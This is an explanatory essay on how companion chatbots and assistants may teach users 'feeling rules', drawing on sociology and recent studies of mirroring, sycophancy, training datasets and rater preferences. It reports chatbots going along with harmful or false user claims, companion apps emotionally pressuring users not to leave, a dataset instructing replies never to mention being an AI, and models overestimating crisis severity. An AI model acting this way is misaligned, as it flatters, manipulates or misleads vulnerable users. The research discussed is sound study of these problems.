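# Companion chatbots as a source of norms about what users should feel

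## What are feeling rules, and why might a chatbot supply them?

Companion chatbots, such as Replika and Character.AI, are conversational AI products designed for friendship, romance or ongoing company. People also confide in general assistants such as ChatGPT and in chatbots that follow methods from psychotherapy. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her father died three weeks ago and that she has not cried. The chatbot replies that numbness is normal and that everyone grieves at their own pace. This may well comfort her, but it also implies something about which feelings go with a death and how soon they should arrive, and she may keep measuring herself against it after she closes the app.

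Sociologists use the term "emotional norms" for shared standards about which feelings are appropriate in a situation, how strong they should be and how long they should last. Arlie Hochschild, an American sociologist, introduced much of the subject's vocabulary in a 1979 article, *Emotion Work, Feeling Rules, and Social Structure*, and a 1983 book, *The managed heart*. She uses "feeling rule" to mean an emotional norm that governs what people try to feel, not only what they show. People rarely notice these rules while following them, so Hochschild (2012, a reissue of the 1983 book) looked for them in moments when what people felt differed from what they thought they should feel.

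### Grief at a funeral

Mourners are expected to feel sad, and Hochschild collected accounts from people who believed they had mourned wrongly. A nineteen-year-old was very upset when her grandfather died but kept thinking she shouldn't be, because they had not been that close. A widow felt free when she had expected to grieve, and told nobody. Her old friends watched her make a new life and concluded that she had not loved her husband. Her grief came more than a year later, after she had moved away and begun another serious relationship. A sixth-grader learned of his grandfather's death by telephone, went back to class and said that nothing had happened, because a boy who cried there would have been seen as a sissy. The rules in these stories cover how much to grieve, when, and in front of whom. Because the stories are recollections, they are better evidence of the standards people thought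 they had broken than of how widely others held those standards.

Other people enforce feeling rules with what Hochschild called rule reminders. A friend might ask why you are depressed when you have just won the prize you always wanted, or somebody at a party might ask whether it isn't incredible. People also scold and shun, but in her account a gentle gesture is usually enough. One woman could not cry after her father's death, though everyone expected her to, until people told her "It's okay to let go" and those words brought the tears. The chatbot's remark about numbness has much the same form, but it excuses the mourner from crying.

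A reply of this kind still takes a stance on which feelings need an excuse, even though it may seem to lift a rule rather than impose one. Hochschild allowed for the belief that no feeling rule should apply, and gave the example of a father who was horrified at his rage towards a squalling baby and told himself that the rage was all right and only acting on it was bad. Her account also suggests a test that limits what counts as a feeling rule. Friends stay silent when a feeling matches their expectations and ask for an explanation when it does not. If a chatbot accepts numbness after a death without comment but responds to relief at the same death with a gentle question, it treats the two feelings differently, and an observer can record the difference. The next section describes how a reply can do this.

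### Showing, feeling and working at it

A display rule is a norm about which emotions a person may show, whatever the person feels. Hochschild used the example of a bride to distinguish display rules from feeling rules. If the bride feels depressed on a day when she thinks she should be happy, her feeling is wrong by her own standard. If she forces a smile and says "I'm so happy", she seems false because she is showing an emotion she doesn't feel. Someone typing alone to a chatbot doesn't have to control their expression or reassure guests, so display rules probably apply less strongly there than at a wedding. Feeling rules can apply just as strongly, since people often apply them to themselves.

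Emotion work is the effort to change a feeling so that it fits a feeling rule. In a Delta Airlines training class, Hochschild watched flight attendants explain how they coped with anger at passengers. One pretended to be in high spirits and sometimes began to feel that way. This is surface acting, which begins with the outward expression. Another breathed deeply and relaxed her neck muscles. A third told herself that a passenger who drank too much was probably afraid of flying, and thought of him as a little child, after which his yelling no longer made her angry. The second and third attendants used deep acting, which aims at the feeling itself. The third changed her feeling by reinterpreting the event behind it, a method psychologists call reappraisal.

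The airline paid for this effort, and Hochschild's book is mainly about what happens to people who manage their feelings for a wage. A chatbot's replies don't come from an attendant who must stay cheerful, and the user does whatever emotion work the exchange calls for. The software can supply material for deep acting, such as the suggestion that a friend's silence probably came from embarrassment and not contempt.

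Hochschild named two other motives that can produce the same behaviour, which makes a rule's influence hard to measure. The unhappy bride may fight her low mood because she thinks brides should be happy, because depression hurts, or because she wants her in-laws to like her. Hochschild thought the last two motives operate within a context of feeling rules, but an observer who sees only that the bride cheered up cannot tell which motive she had. Likewise, a user who feels calmer after talking to a chatbot may have adopted a standard from it, or may simply have found relief.

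The historian William Reddy, in *The Navigation of Feeling* (2001), added two ideas that apply beyond a single encounter. An emotional regime is the set of feelings that a society or institution approves, together with the rituals, practices and forms of speech that express and instil them. An emotive is a statement about a feeling that helps to change it. A man who says "I'm not angry any more" may become calmer by saying so, or may notice that it sounds false and realise he is still furious. Reddy's main case was France between 1700 and 1850. The royal court tightly regulated expressions of loyalty and anger, and people who found this too great a strain looked for what he called emotional refuges, such as salons and literary circles, where they could speak more freely.

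Reddy's concept of emotives applies fairly well to chatbots, because users have to put their feelings into words. If a user writes that she is angry and the chatbot describes her as hurt, she can adopt the new word or reject it. Reddy had first-person statements in mind, so the rewording becomes an emotive only when she says it of herself. His concept of an emotional regime fits less well, because a chatbot has no ceremonies and cannot ostracise anyone. Still, the company behind it decides how to train one model that answers all of its users, which gives the company a wider reach than any relative or priest had.

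### Who taught the rules before

Hochschild argued that authorities generally maintain feeling rules. A parent shows a child how much to fear the new bull terrier in the neighborhood. Religion provides occasions and customs that set a time and place for grief. After a death in a Jewish household, for example, the family may cover the mirrors and a rabbi may lead a service. Psychiatrists speak of "inappropriate affect" when a patient lacks the expected emotion, and Hochschild pointed out that in doing so they take for granted a cultural standard of what is appropriate.

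Advice books supply feeling rules less directly. Gail Sheehy, who wrote about the predictable crises of adult life, told readers that a restless vitality wells up as people approach thirty. The pattern was supposed to reassure readers about these crises, but the historian Christopher Lasch objected that they would come to worry just as much about departing from it. Hochschild agreed that checking oneself for restlessness could become part of turning thirty. Much the same objection applies to a chatbot that describes the usual course of grief or a breakup. A description of what most people feel reassures those who match it, but leaves others having to explain why they feel differently.

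An authority can change a feeling rule without stating one. The sociologist Robert Weiss and his colleagues ran a seminar for bereaved people and hesitated to schedule a party because they thought many participants would still consider gaiety forbidden. The participants planned it eagerly, and some of the women came in formal dresses. Weiss later guessed that they saw the party as establishing their right to re-enter the social world.

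By this account a chatbot is an unlikely source of feeling rules, since it holds no office and has no experience of bereavement. Hochschild suggested why people might turn to it anyway. When roles change quickly, people grow unsure which standard applies to them, and experts become more important. Access matters as well. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic's study of conversations with its assistant Claude, found that some people said they were asking an AI because they could not reach or afford a professional. People mentioned other sources of support, such as family, friends and professionals, in 22 percent of cases. This figure is a poor guide to how many people rely on a chatbot alone, because the rest may have had support they did not mention. The study also notes that transcripts cannot show whom a person would otherwise have asked. No one has measured whether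 chatbots replace the older teachers of feeling rules or add to them.

Chatbots may also reinforce feeling rules through repetition. Hochschild described a young woman whose friends believed in sharing everything, including lovers. She accepted the principle, but was horribly hurt when a friend began sleeping with the man she loved, and then felt guilty about her jealousy. At Twin Oaks, a Virginia commune with the same principle, a founder reported that a surprising amount of jealousy disappeared because nobody encouraged members to feel or express it. Hochschild thought it conceivable that the young woman's story would have ended differently if her friends had supported her emotion work as closely as the commune did. If she was right, people need continued support from others to follow a feeling rule, and a chatbot can provide it at any hour. This conjecture rests on Hochschild's own, but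 it would explain why an adviser without rank might still matter.

### A one-sided bond that answers

In *Mass Communication and Para-Social Interaction*, Donald Horton and Richard Wohl (1956) introduced the term "parasocial relationship" for the one-sided bond that radio and television audiences form with performers who do not know them. One of their examples was the Lonesome Gal, an American radio programme in which an unnamed woman spoke tenderly to each listener as though he were the only one. She received thousands of letters, including marriage proposals. The performer controls such a relationship. A listener can accept the role offered or switch off, but nothing he says at home changes what the performer says next. Horton and Wohl did not consider these relationships unhealthy in general. They called them pathological only when they replaced ordinary social life in defiance of reality.

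They also observed, seventy years ago, that programmes teach their audiences how to respond emotionally, partly by having the supporting cast show the proper warmth towards the star.

A chatbot only partly fits the concept of a relationship with a figure who does not know the person. It answers what the user has just written, and many products store details from earlier conversations, so it is not quite true that the chatbot does not know the user. Jaime Banks, who studies human-machine interaction at Syracuse University, told the Washington Post, in an article reprinted by Newsday, that chatbots give off social cues and that many people treat them as social entities in a continuing conversation. But the user risks and owes far less than in a friendship, and will never have to comfort a chatbot after a bereavement. The company can also decide to change or withdraw the product, and some users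 have grieved when this happened, as a later section describes.

The difference matters considerably for emotional norms. The Lonesome Gal could tell men in general that loneliness was nothing to be ashamed of, while a chatbot can say so to one user about her loneliness after her divorce, and can answer when she disagrees. People may find a standard harder to dismiss when it is applied to their own case than when it is addressed to a mass audience. This argument is plausible, but the Horton and Wohl essay cannot settle it.

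### Three kinds of chatbot, and how many people confide in them

Companion chatbots, general assistants and therapy-style chatbots differ in what their makers sell. A companion chatbot such as Replika offers a personality, often with a customisable avatar. A general assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude handles many tasks, and its maker may say that it is not designed for emotional support and connection, as Anthropic wrote of Claude in 2025. A therapy-style chatbot such as Wysa follows methods from psychotherapy, whether or not any regulator treats it as a medical treatment. Therapy-style chatbots probably have the most explicit doctrine about feelings, because their methods include one.

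Conversations sometimes cross these boundaries. Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025) reported Anthropic's finding that long counselling or coaching conversations with Claude occasionally turned into companionship, though the users had not come for it.

Estimates of how many people do this vary widely, mainly because researchers count different things. The highest comes from *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026), an Elon University poll whose questionnaire Washington Post journalists helped write. The polling firm YouGov interviewed internet-using American adults online in May 2026, and 27 percent of a matched sample of 4,031 counted as "companion users". The term covers anyone who turns to AI for emotional or social purposes, not just users of companion chatbots. According to the Post's article, these purposes include entertainment as well as relationship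 advice, romantic chats and connection when alone. The share was 36 percent among adults under 30, 38 percent among those aged 30 to 49, 17 percent among those aged 50 to 64, and 14 percent among those 65 and older. It was 66 percent among people who used chatbots every day.

On a narrower question, nearly four in ten of the companion users, or roughly one in ten of the whole sample, said that they sometimes talked to AI to feel less alone. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), drawing on a February survey of 5,119 people, found that about half of US adults use chatbots at all, and reported a similar figure of one in ten for more personal uses such as emotional advice. The questions differed, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but one in ten is probably a better guide to emotional reliance than 27 percent.

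Company records yield even lower figures because they count conversations or messages, not people. The often-repeated "3 percent" comes from Anthropic's 2025 study of what it called affective conversations, meaning personal exchanges with an emotional or psychological motive, such as seeking counselling, companionship, interpersonal advice or romantic roleplay. ForkLog's *The Overstated Popularity of AI Emotional Support* reports that they made up 2.9 percent of Claude use in an analysis of 4.5 million conversations, with companionship and roleplay together below half a percent. These figures are consistent with the polls. If someone has a hundred conversations with a chatbot in a year and three are about a divorce, she would count in a survey as one person who uses chatbots for emotional support, even though those conversations are only 3 percent of her log.

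Anthropic's 2026 study found that about 6 percent of conversations in its sample sought personal guidance, meaning that people asked what they should do in their own lives. This figure is not comparable with the earlier one, which is about half as large, because the earlier figure counted a different kind of conversation. More than half of the guidance conversations concerned health or careers. Relationships accounted for 12 percent of them, or about 0.7 percent of all conversations in the sample.

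OpenAI's numbers have moved in the same direction and should be read with the same care. In the company's 2025 study, summarised in Tech.co's *73% of ChatGPT Uses Are Non-Work Related, OpenAI Study Finds*, relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9 percent of ChatGPT conversations. By June 2026, according to data the company gave the Post, "self-expression" had reached 9 percent of all messages, more than double its share in August 2024, but that category also includes casual chat. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) also sorts messages by purpose, and its "expressing" class covers users who state views or feelings without seeking information or action. If the woman who reports that she has not cried since her father's death asks for nothing, her message belongs in that class, and Anthropic's count of guidance would not include it.

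Nearly four in ten of the companion users in the Elon poll said they had told AI things they would not tell other people. Such conversations look a good deal like one of Reddy's refuges, where the usual display rules do not apply. They also mean that for some feelings, the chatbot's response is the only one the person gets. No sister or friend has the chance to say that three weeks without crying is normal, or that it is strange.

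## How does a reply tell a user what to feel, and where does the norm come from?

Suppose a man tells a chatbot, "My girlfriend left three weeks ago and I still cry every night." The word "still" suggests that he suspects three weeks is too long, and almost any reply will bear on that suspicion, even though he hasn't asked a question. The five replies below are invented but plausible, and each appears beside the feeling rule it implies.

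| Reply | Implied feeling rule |
|---|---|
| "Take all the time you need." | Grief over a breakup has no deadline, and crying at three weeks needs no excuse. |
| "Let us test the thought behind this." | A feeling should fit the facts, and sadness that goes on like this may rest on a mistaken belief. |
| "You should be angry." | She wronged him by leaving, and anger is the proper response to a wrong. |
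| "I would never leave you." | Someone who loves you stays, and the chatbot's devotion can make up for the loss of hers. |
| "Have you told a friend?" | People should share this much sadness with someone who knows them. |

These rules are inferences from the wording, and another man might infer different ones. "Have you told a friend?" can come across as concern or as a way of closing the subject. Even so, a neutral reply is hard to find. "Take all the time you need" looks like the safest of the five, but it would probably sound wrong if he were still crying after two years, which suggests it implies some time limit.

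### Six channels

A reply can convey a feeling rule in at least six ways. It can call a feeling normal or excessive, name it, mirror it, prescribe how long it should last or how to remedy it, express the chatbot's own feelings, or redirect the user to someone else. Most replies combine several of these.

Judgement is the plainest of these, and a reply can judge a feeling just by questioning it. "Let us test the thought behind this" leaves open whether the crying is excessive but treats it as something to examine. The method comes from cognitive therapy. The chatbot would ask what goes through the man's mind at night, and he might answer that nobody will ever love him again. It would then ask for evidence for and against that belief and help him reach a more accurate one, which is called reappraisal. This may help a good deal when the belief is false. But if he is crying because he loved her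 and she has gone, there is nothing to correct, and a chatbot that keeps looking for an error implies that his grief is a mistake.

A chatbot can prescribe a feeling outright, by saying "You should be angry", or do something similar less openly, by choosing the name for what the user already feels. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 480 items written by experts. In one item, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal immature without saying what is wrong with it, and the junior colleague asks whether the senior employee has any specific suggestions. Most of the models labelled the junior colleague's feeling as grievance, while the experts' answer was aversion or dissatisfaction. The researchers found that models repeatedly mistook restrained resistance for passive hurt, in both Chinese and English.

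The test measured classification, so it cannot show what users do with such labels. The experts' answer is itself a judgement about what people in that position feel. Still, the label affects which response seems appropriate. Someone who is hurt needs comfort, whereas someone who is dissatisfied may want the other person to behave differently. If the man in the example mentions that his girlfriend had been lying to him for months, "that must hurt" and "that sounds infuriating" suggest different things for him to do next.

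Replies also differ in whether they treat a feeling as something to understand or something to fix. In another scenario from Lv and colleagues, a wife had prepared a candlelit anniversary dinner. Her husband came home late without a gift, though he had remembered the birthday of a colleague's wife. The Chinese model Doubao asked whether, as she forced a smile through dinner, it had felt as if something were stuck in her chest. GPT-5 briefly validated her feelings, then moved on to communication frameworks and a list of options. In the study's pairwise comparisons of Chinese replies, Doubao ranked first for empathetic understanding and GPT-5 last. Ranking replies this way also favors one approach, since it assumes that a good reply to hurt keeps its focus on the hurt.

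When a reply prescribes how long a feeling should last, it often does so through a reassurance. "Healing takes time" presents the man's grief as a process with an end, and a list of self-care activities sets out what he should do in the meantime. Krueger and Roberts (2024), in *Real Feeling and Fictional Time in Human-AI Interactions*, argue that an artificial agent can help to "stabilise, subdue, prolong, or intensify" a person's emotional condition. A chatbot could therefore affect how long the man grieves without mentioning a length of time, by returning to the subject each night or by changing it.

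Krueger and Roberts also think that when a chatbot shows feelings, users take part in an elaborate make-believe in which it has a life of its own, even when nobody is looking at it. On this view, "I would never leave you" can affect the man even if he doesn't believe the chatbot loves him, just as a film can affect someone who knows its characters aren't real. Inside the make-believe, the line sets an example of how a partner feels, and his girlfriend falls short of it. The line also gives him a part to play, because devotion usually calls for some gratitude in return.

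*I think I misspoke earlier. My bad!* applies Hochschild's concept of feeling rules to ChatGPT, Replika and Tessa, a chatbot from the National Eating Disorders Association in the United States. It focuses mainly on the emotions the chatbots themselves display, and examines how the chatbots exploit, reinforce or violate people's internalised guidelines about appropriate and credible emotional expression. All three could follow basic rules, such as apologising when someone noticed an error. The paper concludes that this may not be enough to keep users interested once they lose patience with the lack of meaningful, accurate information. It also traces some potential harms to the developers' beliefs and intentions.

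These are rules about how a speaker should behave, so they are closer to display rules for the chatbot than to feeling rules for the user. Trust connects the two. An apology at the right moment makes a chatbot seem like a competent member of the same emotional culture, and the paper's argument that apparent care quickly wins users' trust supports this. People may then be more likely to accept a judgement about their own grief from such a speaker, but this is conjecture.

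Unlike the other channels, redirecting conveys a norm about where a user should take a feeling. "Have you told a friend?" is a boundary-maintaining reply, one that states the AI's limits or points the user towards other people. It implies that the man's sadness is something to share. Suggesting that he see a therapist goes further, because it implies that three weeks of crying needs professional help, and he may hear it as the judgment he feared.

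### Mirroring in shared chats

Mirroring is easier to measure than the other channels because software can score the emotion in every message. For *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025), Chu, Gerard and colleagues collected screenshots of conversations that users had posted in Reddit forums about companion chatbots between January 2022 and December 2023. They kept the 17,822 conversations in which at least one user message was strongly emotional, and used a classifier to score all 114,268 messages for joy, sadness, disgust, fear, surprise, anger, love and optimism.

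The chatbots tended to answer each of the eight emotions with the same emotion, though far from always. The association between the dominant emotions of a message and its reply had a Cramér's V of 0.18 (0 means no association and 1 a perfect one), which rose to 0.23 when the user's message was strongly emotional. After such a message, the chatbot also expressed more of the user's emotion than it usually did in the same conversation. Other emotions rose less, so the chatbots were not just expressing more emotion in general.

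Over whole conversations, the chatbots expressed less anger and disgust than the users did, and more joy, love and optimism, with the largest gaps for love and optimism. Sadness was about equal, and the chatbots expressed slightly more fear. These differences were all small, and they are compatible with the mirroring, because an angry message could draw more anger than usual from a chatbot that still expressed less anger than its user overall.

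For the man in the example, a reply following this pattern would share his sadness and add some hope, since the chatbots answered sadness with more optimism but less joy. If he wrote that he was furious with his girlfriend, the reply would probably express some anger, but less than his own. This difference fits Hochschild's test for a feeling rule, which is whether others receive different feelings differently, because the replies would share sadness fully but anger only partly. However, the researchers measured emotional tone, not norms, so the feeling rule is an inference from their results.

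Chu and colleagues worried more about what the chatbots accepted. Nearly 27 percent of the conversations contained harassing, violent, sexual or self-harm content. The chatbots played along with 60 to 70 percent of users' sexual and violent messages and 45 percent of harassing ones. The researchers call this emotional sycophancy, which means going along with whatever a user feels, just as ordinary sycophancy means agreeing with whatever a user believes. Their evidence for it is weaker than their evidence for mirroring, because the model that sorted the replies into types matched human annotators' labels only 61 percent of the time.

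Role-play complicates both findings. The most common themes in the corpus were fictional characters and romantic or sexual scenes, and a chatbot playing a vampire answers rage with rage because the plot calls for it. Users also chose which screenshots to post, and probably preferred the sensational ones. The chatbots are now several generations old. The study is good evidence that companion chatbots could track a user's feelings closely by 2023, but much weaker evidence about an ordinary conversation over a breakup today.

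### Human text and example replies

A language model can pick up feeling rules at every stage of its training. In pre-training, it learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text, most of it written by people. In instruction tuning, it learns to imitate example replies to requests. In preference tuning, developers train it on comparisons between replies so that it produces more of what raters liked.

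People have written about breakups in novels, song lyrics, advice columns and forums, and all five replies have precedents there. Learning from human text also seems to make models somewhat inclined to side with whoever is speaking. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small models whose developers had released a version from each stage of training. After pre-training, before they were trained as assistants, the models already took the user's side on about 72 percent of opinion questions, where 50 percent would be neutral.

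Language models seem to learn to comfort users mostly during instruction tuning, when they are trained on example replies. Yang and colleagues tested models on requests for advice and accounts of personal conflicts, and combined measures of how often each model validated the user's emotions, avoided direct guidance and accepted the user's premise into one score. Instruction tuning raised this score from 41 to 77 percent in SmolLM3, from 53 to 84 percent in OLMo 3 and from 48 to 75 percent in Tülu 3. Preference tuning then changed it by at most four points, and lowered it in two of the three models.

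This corrects the usual account of sycophancy, in which models learn to agree because raters like to hear that they are right. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers, who choose the example replies, may be more responsible than raters. But they acknowledge that larger commercial models, already preference-tuned, generated many of those replies. Raters' tastes may therefore have influenced the replies indirectly, which weakens the conclusion somewhat. The three models studied are also very small by current standards.

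Another limitation is that the score counts emotional validation whether or not it was warranted, so a model that told the crying man his sadness was understandable would score as more sycophantic. The result is better evidence of when models learn to say "that is understandable", which is a question about norms, than of when they learn to say it when it isn't warranted.

### How a dataset encodes validation

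Some researchers label example replies by the kind of support they offer, which makes the norms unusually easy to see. *Chain of Strategy Optimization Makes Large Language Models Better Emotional Supporter* (Zhao, Sui and colleagues, 2025) introduces ESC-Pro, a dataset of 423 support conversations expanded from 100 existing ones. Each reply has one of eight strategy labels. One label, "emotional validation", means acknowledging and validating the user's emotions without judgement. It combines several older categories, including "normalize experiences", "reflective statements" and "clarification". Telling a man that his crying is normal and asking him what he means by it therefore get the same label, though only the first tells him that his reaction is acceptable.

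The other strategies are affirmation, collaborative planning, empathetic statements, avoiding judgement, offering different perspectives, reframing negative thoughts and sharing information. Most of the five replies to the crying man would fit one of the strategies. "Take all the time you need" would probably count as validation, "Let us test the thought behind this" as reframing, and "Have you told a friend?" as planning. "You should be angry" fits none of them, because no strategy aims to make a feeling stronger. The paper describes the supporter's goal as reducing the intensity of the other person's emotion. That goal sets a feeling rule, that distress should come down, before anyone has written a reply.

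To decide which replies were good, Zhao and colleagues had the model GPT-4o mini play the person in distress, the supporter, an adviser who ranked the available strategies, and the judge. Starting from an existing conversation, the software tried out different strategies at each turn, simulated how the conversation would continue, and scored the results. The judge gave marks from 0 to 4 for empathy (E), information (I), resemblance to a human (H) and choice of strategy (S). The reward was

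R = (E + I + H + 7S) / 10 − 3.

The fraction is a weighted average in which strategy counts for 70 percent. The researchers kept a reply as a preferred example only if its reward exceeded 0.5, which requires a weighted average above 3.5 out of 4. A reply that scores 3 for strategy and 4 for everything else averages 3.3, so it is not kept. In practice, a model trained on the dataset learns the judge's opinion of which strategy suits which moment.

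In one published example, a woman is separating from her husband after five years of marriage. The supporter uses emotional validation in four of its first five turns, telling her among other things that it is normal to feel overwhelmed and natural to blame herself. When she asks how to start healing, the preferred reply is an affirmation, telling her that growth is possible, that she should look after herself and see people who lift her spirits, that a therapist might help, and that she is stronger than she realises. One rejected reply tells her that healing is a journey and not a race. Another invites her to choose one small step for the week. It appears twice in identical words, labelled once as collaborative planning and once as avoiding judgement, so the labels seem rather loose.

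It is hard to see why the dataset favors encouragement over a small practical step when someone has just asked for advice. Human evaluators who compared 100 pairs of replies did prefer the dataset's choices on strategy, by 61 percent to 15, but on empathy the margin was only 46 percent to 33. The remaining comparisons were ties. Validation is most common early in the dataset's conversations, and affirmation becomes more frequent towards the end. A model trained on it would learn that feelings should unfold in a particular order, in which someone first acknowledges the sadness and the person then cheers up.

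Replies are also scored on human resemblance, with the top score going to a supporter with no apparent difference from a human friend, and the model was instructed not to mention being an AI. A model trained on this data would be less likely to remind the crying man that it is an AI. Zhao and colleagues present their work as research, not as a product for people in distress, and nothing indicates that a commercial chatbot was trained on ESC-Pro. But ESC-Pro is an example of how such norms can get into training data, and companies rarely open their own training data to the same inspection.

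### What raters and automated judges reward

Even if the norm comes mostly from example replies, preference tuning can reinforce it. *ELEPHANT* (2025) examined 1,404 requests for personal advice in three datasets of compared replies. The preferred replies contained significantly more emotional validation and more indirect language than the rejected ones, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. Raters therefore seem to prefer comforting replies, but not necessarily replies that agree with the user.

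Whether comfort counts as sycophancy depends on what the reply affirms. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Meta, therefore sorted users' claims by whether they deserved agreement. The crying man's sadness is a personal experience that nobody else can check, so a chatbot does nothing wrong by accepting it. If he adds that his girlfriend left because she is incapable of love, he is making a claim about another person, and a chatbot that agrees is doing more than comforting him.

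In the three preference datasets that Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied, raters favoured the more agreeable reply only weakly, and ties were the most common result. The preferred reply was more often the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. The datasets differed more on false moral and interpersonal claims, the sort that the man might make. For these, the margin in favour of agreeable replies was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote for the reply they like better, and minus 2.3 in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to capture a range of values. A company that trained its model on Chatbot Arena would teach it to take a jilted man's side more readily than a company that used Community Alignment.

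Developers increasingly use another model to rate replies, and the norm then depends on the written instructions given to that model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write marking criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for supportiveness equated supporting a person with supporting their opinions, rewarding replies that "validate their views" and penalising those that "challenge the user's position". The criteria for social harmony rewarded avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong.

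The researchers then trained a small Llama model with these criteria and with criteria that favoured the opposite of each value. After 1,000 steps, the models trained towards the 20 values agreed inappropriately in 39.9 percent of cases on average, against 36.9 percent for their opposites. Supportiveness produced the largest gap, at six points. The effect is modest, and the researchers had picked values that seemed likely to produce it. Some values picked at random increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. The experiment establishes that a kindly worded instruction can contain an incentive to agree, and that training strengthens it.

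### Personas, safety rules and the business

Companies add instructions for particular products on top of this training. A girlfriend persona has a standard of feeling written into it, and "I would never leave you" follows from the role. Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, note that Replika advertises "the AI companion who cares" and that Nomi, a competitor, promises one with a soul. They also cite Depounti and colleagues (2022), who found that men on Reddit enjoyed "training" their Replikas into ideal girlfriends. These users supply part of the norm themselves, then hear it back from what feels like another person. A man who has trained a companion never to be cross with him may learn to see crossness in a partner as a defect, though Muldoon and Parke argue this from cultural theory and do not measure it.

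Information about the user can have a similar effect. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before a message, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of seven percentage points across 14 models. The increases ranged from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person had little effect. The profiles and messages were synthetic, so the figures do not show how often this happens in real use. But they suggest that a chatbot with the man's earlier complaints about his girlfriend in its memory may be more likely to blame her.

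Safety rules instead push chatbots to redirect users. In the Reddit conversations, Chu and colleagues found that polite refusals reached 12 percent when users brought up self-harm, while the chatbots refused or deflected other harmful content less than 10 percent of the time. Caution also affects what seems normal. Lv and colleagues found that most models overestimated the severity of a crisis when the signals were mixed. Several assigned a raised risk to someone who complained of stress at work but was looking forward to a holiday. A chatbot that answers three weeks of crying with a crisis line number may protect a user who is in more danger than he has said, but it may also persuade another user that ordinary heartbreak is an emergency.

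Companies also have a commercial interest in which reply the man gets. "Have you told a friend?" may end the conversation, while "I would never leave you" gives him a reason to come back. The developer of a companion app can profit by prolonging the loneliness it promises to relieve, a conflict Muldoon and Parke call the engagement-wellbeing paradox. They accept that the interests of companies and users coincide up to a point, since people pay for what they value, but think these interests conflict when deeper attachment and longer use harm the user's wellbeing.

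By selling companionship to individuals, companies present loneliness as a personal problem to manage rather than a result of how people live and work together. Users can absorb this norm even if a chatbot never states it.

The argument rests on incentives, which don't prove that anyone designed a particular reply to serve them. The most direct evidence is about goodbyes. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports that apps from five of six companies put emotional pressure on users who tried to leave. Muldoon and Parke restrict their analysis to companion apps because the makers of general assistants have very different financial incentives. A general assistant that keeps a grieving user talking may do so simply because its training rewarded warm replies.

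### Whose norms result?

A chatbot's emotional norms come from so many sources that they need not match those of any actual group of people. They may not even match those of Americans, although English-language text dominates the training data. Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea in *Expressing Social Emotions* and found that models misrepresented white Americans too.

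*Expressing Social Emotions* started from a survey by Salvador and colleagues (2024) of 598 people in the United States, Mexico and Chile. Participants rated from 1 to 6 how strongly they would express each of 12 emotions in four situations, which were doing well or badly in an exam or assignment and something good or bad happening to friends or family. The survey distinguished socially engaging emotions, which bind people together (friendly feelings, closeness, guilt and shame), from disengaging ones, which assert a person's independence (pride, self-esteem, anger and frustration). One table in the paper swaps anger and guilt, but the paper's definitions and the rest of its text agree on this division. Mexicans and Chileans expressed the engaging emotions more strongly than the disengaging ones, and European Americans did the reverse.

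Bhattacharyya and colleagues put the same questions to six models, including DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and told each model to answer as a Mexican, a Chilean or a white American. They repeated every prompt 190 times. All six models favoured engaging emotions for all the personas, including the American one. When the researchers had the models choose between pairs of emotions instead of rating each one separately, only Gemini switched to the American pattern.

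The models' tilt comes from the positive emotions, where they rated friendliness and closeness well above pride and self-esteem. Among negative emotions, five of the six models rated anger and frustration above guilt and shame, as people do. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest that the tilt may be related to sycophancy, since training rewards models for being warm to the people they talk to. If so, the models brought a chatbot's warmth to their portrayal of white Americans, but the study did not test that explanation.

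The models' answers also varied far less than people's, both within each model and between models. The researchers measured this with the effective number of answers in use, N = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is the share of responses at point i on the six-point scale. N is 1 if all the answers are the same and 6 if they are spread evenly over the scale. For Americans, N was 4.94 among people and averaged 2.79 among the models. For Mexicans the figures were 5.26 and 3.3, and for Chileans 5.26 and 3.23. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, mostly did not widen the range of answers, and it did not reliably bring them closer to people's.

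The Mexican and Chilean personas matched the human answers better when the prompts were in English than when they were in Spanish. So a chatbot that answers in Spanish may not reflect the emotional conventions of Mexico or Chile.

All of these results concern personas, and a model that plays an American badly might still advise one well. The questions covered gestures and facial expressions in front of friends and family, so they tested display rules more than feeling rules. The six models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. Still, the narrow range matters for the man who cries every night. If he asked a dozen friends about it, one would probably tell him to be angry, another would take him out, and a third would admit to having cried for a year, and he could notice that they disagreed. If chatbots give advice with as little variety as they showed in this survey, he could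 ask several of them and mistake their agreement for a fact about grief.

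## Do users take on a chatbot's emotional standards?

A user has taken on an emotional norm from a chatbot only if he holds himself or other people to it. Suppose the man who cries every night asks three chatbots about it, and all of them tell him that three weeks of crying is normal. He may feel better that evening and think no more about it. Or he may come to believe that three weeks is about right, and start to wonder what is wrong with a friend who is still crying after three months. A study that measured only his mood, or how much he liked the chatbots, could not distinguish these two outcomes.

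No published study appears to have directly tested whether people adopt feeling rules from a chatbot, but several experiments have measured something close to it.

### What a direct test would need

The questions would have to be about how people should feel. *Emotion Regulation and Emotion Work*, an article on how psychologists and sociologists think about managing feelings, lists four things a feeling rule can set: a feeling's intensity, direction, duration and object. Participants could read short stories and judge what each of these should be. One story might be about Dan, whose girlfriend left him a month ago after two years together. How sad should he be now, from 0 to 10? After how many weeks, if ever, should he be over it? Would it be all right for him to feel relieved? The researchers would also ask how Dan probably feels, because a chatbot may change people's beliefs about how long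 grief usually lasts without changing their view of how long it should last.

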